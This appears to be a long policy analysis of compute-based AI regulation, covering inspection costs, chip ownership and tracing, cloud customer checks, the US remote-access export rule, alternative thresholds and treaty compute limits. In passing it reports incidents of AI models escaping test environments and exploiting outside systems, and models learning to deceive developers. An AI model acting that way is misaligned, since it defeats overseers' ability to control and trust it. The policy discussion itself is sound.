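expected penalty = chance of detection × size of the penalty

The chance of detection depends on how many targets the regulator has to cover. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, its regulator has $10 million a year for inspections, and each inspection has a 50% chance of finding a violation. The figures in this table are either invented or calculated from the invented ones.

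| | Ten large sites | Ten thousand small sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at each site | 100,000 | 100 |
| Cost of one inspection | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Inspections a year | 20, or two per site | 500, or one for every 20 sites |
| Chance of detecting a violation in a year | 75% | 2.5% |
| Operator's gain from the violation | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Penalty needed to cancel the gain | $67 million | $2 million |

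To deter a violation, the penalty has to be only a third larger than the gain at a large site, but 40 times the gain at a small one. If chips cost $25,000 each, a $2 million penalty would take most of the value of a small operator's equipment, and increasing a fine beyond what a company owns adds no deterrence. Inspecting every small site twice a year would cost the regulator $400 million.

The regulator would also have to know where all the sites are. If it knew of only 2,500, it could inspect a fifth of those each year, but the operators of the other 7,500 would face no risk of inspection. Anyone who planned to break the rules would then have a reason not to register.

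The result depends heavily on the cost of inspecting a small site. In the example, inspection costs $200 per chip at a small site and $5 at a large one, because travelling to a site and reading its records takes time however few chips it has. If software could inspect a small site remotely for $500, $10 million would pay for two inspections of every small site and the large sites would lose their advantage, although someone would still have to find the small ones.

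The example also assumes that each site has one operator with one set of records. A cloud company's data centre may serve hundreds of customers, any of whom might break the law without the company's knowledge. The regulator can therefore have far more than ten parties to monitor across ten buildings, and it needs to know who is using the chips as well as who owns them.

### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

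Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents.

The five sites with the most compute in Epoch AI's data together hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.1 million and can draw 946 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. A regulator that inspected those five sites would cover more computing power than any one AI developer used at the end of 2025.

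The companies that develop the models often don't own the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. The last column lists the main owners of that hardware, largely from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|
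| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

These developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30% of the world's total, and seven companies' records would account for most of it. This is good evidence for regulating concentrated, attributable compute, because an agency would have fewer firms to contact than in most industries with comparable stakes.

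But the 29% of compute that the five biggest owners don't hold comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,500, so the other owners could carry out well over a hundred such runs at once. Some of these owners are large and easy to identify, such as CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. Others are Chinese companies that a Western regulator can't inspect, and Epoch AI's estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips.

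### From the factory to the training run

A regulator may have to trace the chips through five sets of records, each held by a different party, to hold someone responsible for a training run.

The first record is the order book of the chip factory, or foundry, which shows which company ordered a batch, though that company may be buying for someone else. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, added checks for foundries and for the firms that package and test chips in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). In November 2026, BIS began requiring foundries to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips, unless it has approved or authorised the designer, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Designers based in some countries,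 including Israel, can't qualify as authorised.

When NVIDIA or another chip company sells finished chips, its invoice names the immediate customer. According to Epoch AI, that can be a firm that assembles servers rather than the one that will run them. The assembler knows the next buyer, who may resell the servers. Each sale leaves a record, but no single party necessarily has all the records. Sastry and colleagues suggest closing this gap with an international registry, to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced chip. They compare it to the American rule that businesses must report cash payments above $10,000. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to remove or forge, and they leave open how to add one cheaply.

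Once the servers are in a building, the operator's inventory shows which chips are there, but it can be harder to tell who owns them. A technology company may share ownership with the data centre's developer or with outside investors, often through a company set up for that one project. Epoch AI assigns such chips to an owner informally, but a law needs a formal rule. For most regulatory purposes, it would be better to assign the chips to the party that controls access to them, regardless of who owns them.

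The cloud company's billing records then link the machines to the customer using them, unless that customer rents them out again. Microsoft, for example, rents some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and supplies it to its own customers. The company that runs the chips may know only that Microsoft is paying for them. A regulator would need Microsoft's records to identify the developer, and it might never get such records from a less cooperative intermediary in another country.

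The last step is to link a customer's computing to a particular training run, and the developer has the best records for this. A cloud provider knows how many chip-hours a customer used, but not which model they went into. It may be able to tell training from inference by watching network traffic, because a cluster that serves a model to users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one used for training mostly reads data stored nearby. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, since much of the work looks like inference.

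A provider also sees only its own share of the work. If a developer performs 4 × 10^25 operations with each of three providers, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, above California's threshold, but no single provider's records would show that total. Sastry and colleagues describe research projects to develop chips that would keep a secure log of their work, and methods that would let a developer prove how much compute went into a run without revealing the model. Until such tools are ready, outside records can show that a developer had enough compute for a large run, but a regulator needs the developer's own records to show how the developer used it.

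### Making cloud companies identify their customers

Sastry and colleagues propose a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies, which would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and report very large uses of compute to a regulator. In his 2023 executive order, President Biden planned to require such checks for foreign customers. Cloud companies already measure usage for billing, so most of the extra work would be verifying identities.

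A provider that knows its customers can also help in an emergency. If investigators traced a cyberattack to an AI system, the provider could shut the system down and identify the account holder. Sastry and colleagues compare this to policing anonymous websites that sell illegal drugs, where the hosting company is often the only party authorities can reach.

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 contained a detailed version of the idea. It applied to anyone operating a cluster with a speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Before a customer used enough compute to train a model that the bill covered, the operator would have had to:

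- record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep logs of the internet addresses from which the customer used the machines;
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was running.

SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to keep records of their compliance for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. Its successor, SB 53, places no such duties on cloud companies. California therefore relies on developers to recognise that they have crossed the threshold and report it. That works for companies as prominent as OpenAI, which couldn't hide a new model, but the state has no independent way to find a developer that doesn't report.

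Collecting this information is itself risky. A regulator's list of the largest compute users would reveal a good deal about companies' plans and countries' capabilities, so spies and competitors would want it. Sastry and colleagues warn that even an employee who leaves the regulator for an AI company could take valuable knowledge along. They recommend limiting such rules to industrial-scale compute, which would keep the list short and leave out ordinary cloud users. The narrow focus would therefore reduce this risk as well as the cost of inspections.

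### The American rule on remote access

The most ambitious know-your-customer rule so far comes from export control. From the early 2020s, the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying its most advanced AI chips, but they could still rent the chips in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

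The new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in China or certain other countries. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit equals about 760 H100s. It equals at most 86 of NVIDIA's current Rubin chips, or little more than one rack.

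That is a very low limit compared with those in the safety laws. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. They would draw around 1.4 megawatts, too little for a satellite search to find reliably. BIS therefore depends on records of who the customers are, and it has several ways to get them:

- An exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.
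- Operators are liable too. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the operator later rents them to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- BIS adds together the capacity of sites that work as a single pool, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings.
- The rule extends to indirect customers, such as a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one.

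Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes.

This is the clearest example of how the four properties can work together. The United States has no authority to inspect most data centres in Malaysia. But their operators want American-designed chips, few companies make those chips, and a seller can refuse to deliver until it has seen an operator's customer records. The threat of losing future chips gives operators a reason to keep those records honestly.

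BIS's legal power to do this is less certain. It used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside export controls, because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the customer. BIS also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule is only two weeks old, so there is no evidence yet on how many foreign data centres will hand over their customers' details.

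The rule is also easier to enforce than a safety law would be, because it depends mostly on who the customer is. The customer's use of the chips matters only for an exemption covering systems that do nothing but recommend products or content. An exporter has to report that use to BIS, and an outsider would find it hard to verify. A safety regulator would have that problem in every case, because it needs to know what a company is training as well as who the company is.

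### Compute as a first filter

Even with complete records, a regulator would know only how much compute a developer had used, and a large training run can produce a harmless model. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks. They argue that a threshold should be an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination but doesn't by itself decide what safeguards they need.

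In their scheme, crossing the threshold has two main effects. The regulator learns that the model exists, and the company has to pay to test whether it is dangerous. The test results determine the safeguards. A law can require some precautions from the start based on compute alone, but the company should be able to drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

Heim and Koessler think that capability tests and risk estimates are better measures of risk than compute, but harder to carry out. They think a first filter has to work early and with little effort, before there are any test results or users to count.

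Most current laws broadly fit this scheme because they require developers to assess and manage risks without prescribing the safeguards in detail. A law that required approval before release could also fit if the decision depended on tests of the model, but a ban on all training above a fixed amount of compute would not.

### The objection that regulators look where it is easy

Critics can say that compute thresholds target what is easy to measure rather than what is dangerous. Heim and Koessler list six useful features of training compute, and only one is that it tracks risk. The others are that it is easy to measure, hard to circumvent, known before training, open to outside checks and proportional to cost. These are mostly reasons why compute is convenient for regulators, and they would be just as true if the danger lay elsewhere.

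The idea of a first filter answers only half of this objection. Later tests can correct the filter's mistakes about models above the threshold, by showing that a large model is harmless. They can't correct its mistakes about models below it, because nobody has to run the tests:

share of dangerous models found = share above the threshold × share of those that the tests identify

If 80% of dangerous models are above the threshold and the tests identify 90% of those, the regulator finds 72% of all dangerous models. If 30% are above the threshold, the regulator finds 27% with the same tests, and perfect tests would find only 30%.

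Supporters reply that new dangers are more likely to appear in the largest training runs. Sastry and colleagues note that frontier models frequently introduce new capabilities and that larger training runs have reliably produced better models. A regulator that watches the largest runs should therefore see many new dangers while only a few companies can create them. That gives it time to prepare, though how much depends on how quickly cheaper models catch up. Both papers also concede that some small, specialised models could be dangerous, and propose dealing with those through other laws.

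This is a good argument for using a compute threshold, but a weaker one for relying on it alone. If dangerous capabilities reach smaller models within months, early warning will help only a government that has other powers ready. Heim and Koessler themselves suggest adding capability tests or user counts as compute becomes a less reliable guide to risk. EU officials can designate a model below the threshold. California officials can't, so the objection to relying on compute alone is stronger there.

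## The case for regulating by capability, company or use instead

Critics of compute thresholds think a count of operations should not decide which developers have extra duties. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. If they don't, a legal threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations is arbitrary. The main alternatives are to base duties on tests of what models can do, on the company's size or research spending, or on how people use AI.

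### From compute to capability to risk

A compute threshold rests on the assumptions that models trained with more compute are more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws on Hooker's essay, disputes both. Cohere sells language models to businesses, and Hooker headed its research lab at the time.

The paper challenges the first assumption by listing ways to improve a model with little extra training compute. A developer can remove duplicates from the training data, train the model on a stronger model's outputs, or connect it to outside tools. The paper also cites small models that outperformed much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters), which beat Falcon 180B (180 billion).

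This example is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters rather than compute. Falcon 180B's developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. The parameter-based formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, so Falcon had about 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Llama 3 also came out seven months after Falcon 180B.

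Transformer's October 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Both claims can be true, because a new small model may beat an old large one while the best current model is still a large one. Cohere's evidence therefore counts against a threshold meant to catch every model with a given ability, but much less against one meant to identify the most advanced models of the time.

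Cohere rejects the second assumption because danger also depends on the training data, the safety training and the setting in which people use the model. It compares counting operations to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, when the same wattage can run a refrigerator or flow through a dangling live wire. Two similar models may have the same training compute, but a mistake matters far more in one that summarises hospital patients' notes than in one that searches a historical archive.

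The Transformer essay concedes that thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and fake sexual images, which need other rules. It defends them for "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but the next generation may have, such as giving an amateur real help with a bioweapon. Cohere worried that such hypothetical dangers would distract safety teams from bias and misinformation. That worry is less persuasive now than it was in 2024. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

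### Developers already want to use less compute

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, raised a different objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). He compared compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US banking law, which regulates banks differently depending on their size. That creates some bad incentives, but banks generally still want to grow. AI developers would look for ways to use less compute even without a threshold, because compute costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

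Ball thinks that if lawmakers keep raising the threshold to follow the largest training runs, it will apply only to a few large companies, which in Ball's view already take safety seriously. Smaller developers would reach the same capabilities soon afterwards but have no duties. If lawmakers leave the threshold alone, Ball expects cheaper computing to bring much of the industry under it.

Forecasts support the second half of this argument. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. For the American threshold of 10^26, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues wanted a threshold that covers 10 to 20 models.

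Ball's point about cost applies best to developers that are catching up, because they can copy a known capability with less compute. The leading developers have mostly used their savings for larger runs. Transformer would deliberately take the first of Ball's two paths: test every model above the threshold, and raise the threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous. That keeps the burden on a handful of companies but doesn't address the smaller developers that follow them. The essay leaves open whether the threshold should eventually rise or fall.

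The count itself may also become harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give several examples:

- Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a law has to settle whether the repeated work counts.
- If a model goes on learning after release, all the compute that serves its users might count as training.
- If a regulated model discovers a more efficient design, a developer could use it to train a powerful successor below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor inherits the duties.

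Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions can be answered, but they worry that different states will answer them differently and that developers will exploit the ambiguities to stay below the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines show that a regulator can settle many such questions.

### Newsom's veto and the California report

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's threshold because small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

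These objections support different laws. A legislature worried about dangerous small models would test models' capabilities, while one worried about how hospitals and lenders use AI would regulate those uses.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its duties are lighter than SB 1047's would have been, which reduces the inconsistency with his veto. The plan Newsom presented in November 2026 is closer to the veto message. According to Random Lengths News, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the legislature takes "all" literally, even a small start-up would have to pay for those tests.

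In the month of the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on governing AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts thresholds into four kinds and compares each with a rule from another field.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Comparable rule |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US businesses with at most ten employees needn't keep certain injury logs |
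| The cost of development | Training compute | US plants need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
| The model | Score on a hacking test | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of threshold that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups can use headcount or revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse can use test results. Lawmakers should then consider how early a developer can know the figure, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because companies that decide for themselves whether a law applies may decide that it doesn't, a lesson Bommasani and colleagues draw from an earlier AI policy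 in New York.

The report concludes that lawmakers shouldn't use compute alone and that, if they use it at all, it may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. Heim and Koessler had proposed something similar, so the experts Newsom consulted were closer to the defenders of thresholds than his veto message was. Arnold and Bernardo, in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, likewise called compute thresholds effective for giving a policy the right scope, provided that lawmakers pair them with other tools and have a capable body update them.

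### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold needs a list of dangerous abilities, a test for each one and a score at which duties begin. The US government set out to create one in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency controls that designation, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

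The order asks developers to give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks wrote that it should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities. The order sets no compute threshold, so a small model with a high score could qualify.

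Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to tailor a model to it, but also stops them from working out in advance whether a model will qualify. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A compute threshold has the opposite weakness, because developers know it months ahead and can plan around it.

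Test results also arrive late, because a developer can't fully test a model that it hasn't finished training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the developer, would probably arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. Someone might also steal the model, or the developer might use it internally, before the tests are complete.

Even a finished test can understate what a model can do, because the score depends on how much time, how many attempts and which tools the testers allow. Suppose that duties begin when a model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks, and that a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in one attempt. With ten independent attempts, the chance rises to

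1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

The same model therefore scores well below the threshold when allowed one attempt and above it when allowed ten. A developer that wants a low score can allow only one attempt, but a criminal who can tell whether an attack worked will keep trying.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers could game such a law more simply by not looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. Independent testers would reduce this problem, but there are few of them. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI.

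California passed two laws in September to build up this profession. AI auditors will have to register with the state, and organisations that meet a higher standard can apply for state credentials. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws as passed don't require registration until 2029. Newsom has since moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

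Transformer's main objection to capability thresholds is their cost. Unless another rule first limits which models must be tested, every new model needs expensive tests for dangerous abilities. Many start-ups couldn't afford them, and testers would spend most of their time on models that nobody expects to be dangerous.

Supporters of capability thresholds could answer that a cheap general test can narrow down which models to examine as well as compute can. Cohere suggests something similar, with closer scrutiny for models that score in the top percentiles of regularly updated benchmarks. Officials wouldn't have to keep revising a number, because the standard would rise as models improved. But a percentile ranks models without measuring how dangerous they are. A percentile rule would cover some models even if all were harmless, and if dozens could help someone make a weapon, it would cover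 only those with the highest scores.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the duties on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so US law regulates drugs one product at a time. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so many financial rules apply to the whole institution. They think AI developers are more like banks, because a widely used model constantly faces new kinds of attack and needs continuous monitoring.

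Some of the dangers they describe have little to do with any one model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm poorly, and a foreign government could steal it and build a powerful model. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might also run hundreds of small models together, each trained with too little compute to cross a threshold.

Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, whatever it calls its models.

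Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this, because it concerns what a company has to do once the law applies. A legislature could use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the companies and then regulate everything they do. SB 53 already does some of this by requiring reports on the risks of internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, though compute would still be difficult to count.

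A spending threshold is easy to apply early because a company sets its budget before it trains a model. Auditors also already check company accounts. Separating AI research from other spending would take more work. Google, for instance, does many kinds of research, and someone would have to decide which salaries and chips count as spending on advanced AI.

A company could also divide its research among subsidiaries so that each spent less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law can already treat related companies as one, and that such schemes would be obvious because the industry has so few frontier firms.

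Ball's earlier argument about compute applies to this proposal too. Research spending is also a cost, and a developer that could get the same results for $900 million would want to do so. Revenue avoids this problem because companies want more of it, but regulators can learn little from it about a company's models.

SB 53 counts a company's revenue from all its businesses. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* objects that imposing different costs on firms engaged in the same activity distorts the market, and that thresholds create sudden jumps in those costs. A large retailer that trained one model above 10^26 operations would have heavier duties than a specialist developer with a better model and $400 million in revenue.

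The biggest gap in regulating by company is that it can miss a small firm with a strong model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size for this reason, citing China's DeepSeek as a small developer with a very influential model. They add that even Anthropic and OpenAI may be relatively small by conventional measures such as headcount. Spending on AI research is a better measure than headcount, but it would still miss a company that matched last year's leaders while spending little.

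Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They favour large investments in protecting critical infrastructure instead. They still want special rules for the leading companies, because some new dangers would arise only at those companies. Supporters of compute thresholds give much the same reason for monitoring the largest training runs.

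### Regulating the use

Use-based rules apply when someone uses AI for a sensitive purpose such as hiring, lending or medical care. They directly address Newsom's second objection, and they leave developers free to train models of any size.

In 2025 Texas considered a broad use-based bill, HB 1709, which would have required developers, distributors and many business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments. It would have covered any system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs or to services such as banking and healthcare. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

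A narrower law could apply only to the final decision, such as whether to hire someone. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that it may be reasonable to make an insurer or bank assess the risks if it uses AI to decide claims or loans. Their objection is strongest where a law makes thousands of ordinary businesses answer technical questions that only the developer could answer.

Use-based rules also reach some dangers too late. If a model learns during training to deceive people, a hospital that buys it has little chance of noticing. A criminal who uses a model to attack a power station won't comply with a rule requiring an impact assessment, although existing criminal law applies.

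Lawmakers can also look at how widely a model is used. When the European Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it can consider whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. User numbers help show how much harm a widespread failure could do, but they are available only after release. A developer that lets anyone download its model may never know how many people use it. Transformer considers this too late for catastrophic risks, since the harm could occur before the users are counted.

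### Requiring both conditions or either

| Trigger | Cost of applying it | When the answer is available | Can outsiders verify it? | How close is it to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low | Before training, as an estimate | Partly, from chip and cloud records | Distant, since it tracks capability only roughly |
| Capability tests | High for each model | After training, or late in it | Yes, if testers have enough access | Close for the dangers they test |
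| Company revenue or research spending | Low, but higher if AI spending has to be separated | Before training | Yes, from audited accounts | Distant for any one model, closer for company-wide failures |
| Use | Low for developers, high across many users | When someone plans a use, or after release | Partly, by inspecting users | Close for mistakes in sensitive work, distant for theft and deception |

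Lawmakers can combine two triggers by requiring both or accepting either. An early version of SB 1047 accepted either, covering models trained with at least 10^26 operations and models expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes how a later version dropped the performance trigger and required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million.

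The amendment ended coverage of small models with the abilities of large ones, and it would also have ended coverage of large models as computing got cheaper. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, so it would have cost less than $100 million once the price of renting an H100 fell below about $1.43 an hour.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a country has 200 models, 20 of them dangerous, and its legislature is considering two thresholds, one on compute and one on company spending.

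| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Spending alone | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Both conditions | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Either condition | 14 | 36 | 50 |

If the law requires both conditions, the regulator has only 20 models to supervise but misses 12 of the 20 dangerous ones. If either condition is enough, it misses six but has to supervise 36 harmless models. A law that requires both is also easier to avoid, because a developer only has to stay below the easier threshold, not both.

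New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 and before the agreed amendments, mixed the two approaches. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), a model qualified if it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, or if its developer had distilled it from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The second route was a sensible way to cover small models with strong abilities. But the duties applied only to developers that had also spent more than $100 million on compute in total, so a small company that distilled another firm's model would have been exempt.

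The two-stage scheme that Transformer defends also restricts a model only if it has enough compute to be tested and then produces a dangerous result. The EU's law is closer to accepting either condition alone, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

Brundage and colleagues mention another possibility, a set of thresholds any one of which would trigger an audit. One would measure general capability and others would measure particular dangers, so that a specialised biological model would be audited even if it did badly at everything else. Technically knowledgeable officials could quickly exempt harmless models. This would reduce the burden of using several triggers, but developers would again depend on officials' judgement, and they would need published criteria to know what to expect.

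## The case for covering small and dispersed compute too

A rule that misses a few dangerous models may be good enough if each does limited harm, but not if a single one could kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty with that danger in mind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere builds it with current methods.

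On that premise, the number of unwatched clusters matters a lot. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of producing such a model in a year. With ten clusters, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. With a thousand clusters, it is about 63%. The one in a thousand figure is invented, but the example shows why someone who fears even a single failure can't ignore small sites just because each one poses little risk.

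Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips is not enough, even though these will soon far outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for about 300 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^24 operations.

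The compute needed to train a dangerous model may also fall. If it fell threefold a year, the rate they assume, a run that needs 32,500 H100s today would need about 130 five years from now. A regulator that had monitored only the largest sites would then have no records of the smaller clusters that could train such a model.

### Four proposals and their numbers

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set compute limits. Those four are the MIRI draft; the "pause button" plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025); *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues (2025); and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Aguirre (2025).

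| Proposal | Ban on training above | H100s for a 90-day run of that size | Approval, licence or report above | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 325 | 10^22 | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 3,250 | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 325,000 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
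| Aguirre | 10^27 | 325,000 | 10^25 | Report above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, or knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. In a post about the numbers, MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. The draft therefore sets the ban a little below the compute used for strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24 operations. This limit, which MIRI admits is a gamble, also leaves some room for better algorithms in the year or two before a treaty could take effect.

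By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty couldn't recall the downloaded copies, but limiting further training to 10^23 operations would stop people from changing them much. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 is high enough that hobbyists shouldn't cross it by accident. Monitoring would also let officials see whether models of a given size were still improving despite the treaty.

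Aguirre's limit of 10^27 was above the compute of any model at the time. It is a backstop against runaway superintelligence, while legal liability and licensing would deal with less extreme systems. Aguirre accepts that a limit would have to be quite low to stop AI that could seriously disrupt society. If the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, they have now reached about 10^27, so the limit would prevent larger ones. *A Narrow Path* has the same limit and aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

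The 10^25 figure is less firm. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban, but the paper that Koopmanschap wrote with Al Ramiah mentions it as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't want capability tests as the main trigger, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They would instead use tests to adjust the threshold. An expert panel could lower it when a model matched an earlier one's scores with less compute.

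Only the MIRI draft covers very small clusters from the start. Aguirre sees a high limit as an advantage because it would place new duties on only a few large companies.

### Why the line is at 16 chips

At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so 16 of them perform

16 × 3.1 × 10^21 ≈ 5 × 10^22 operations.

That is five times the monitoring threshold of 10^22 and a twentieth of the 10^24 at which the ban applies. The 16 chips would pass 10^22 in about 18 days but take five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, so their figures are 7.3 days and two years. On either estimate, someone with 16 hidden chips could finish a run that needed approval within weeks, but would have to wait years to finish a banned one.

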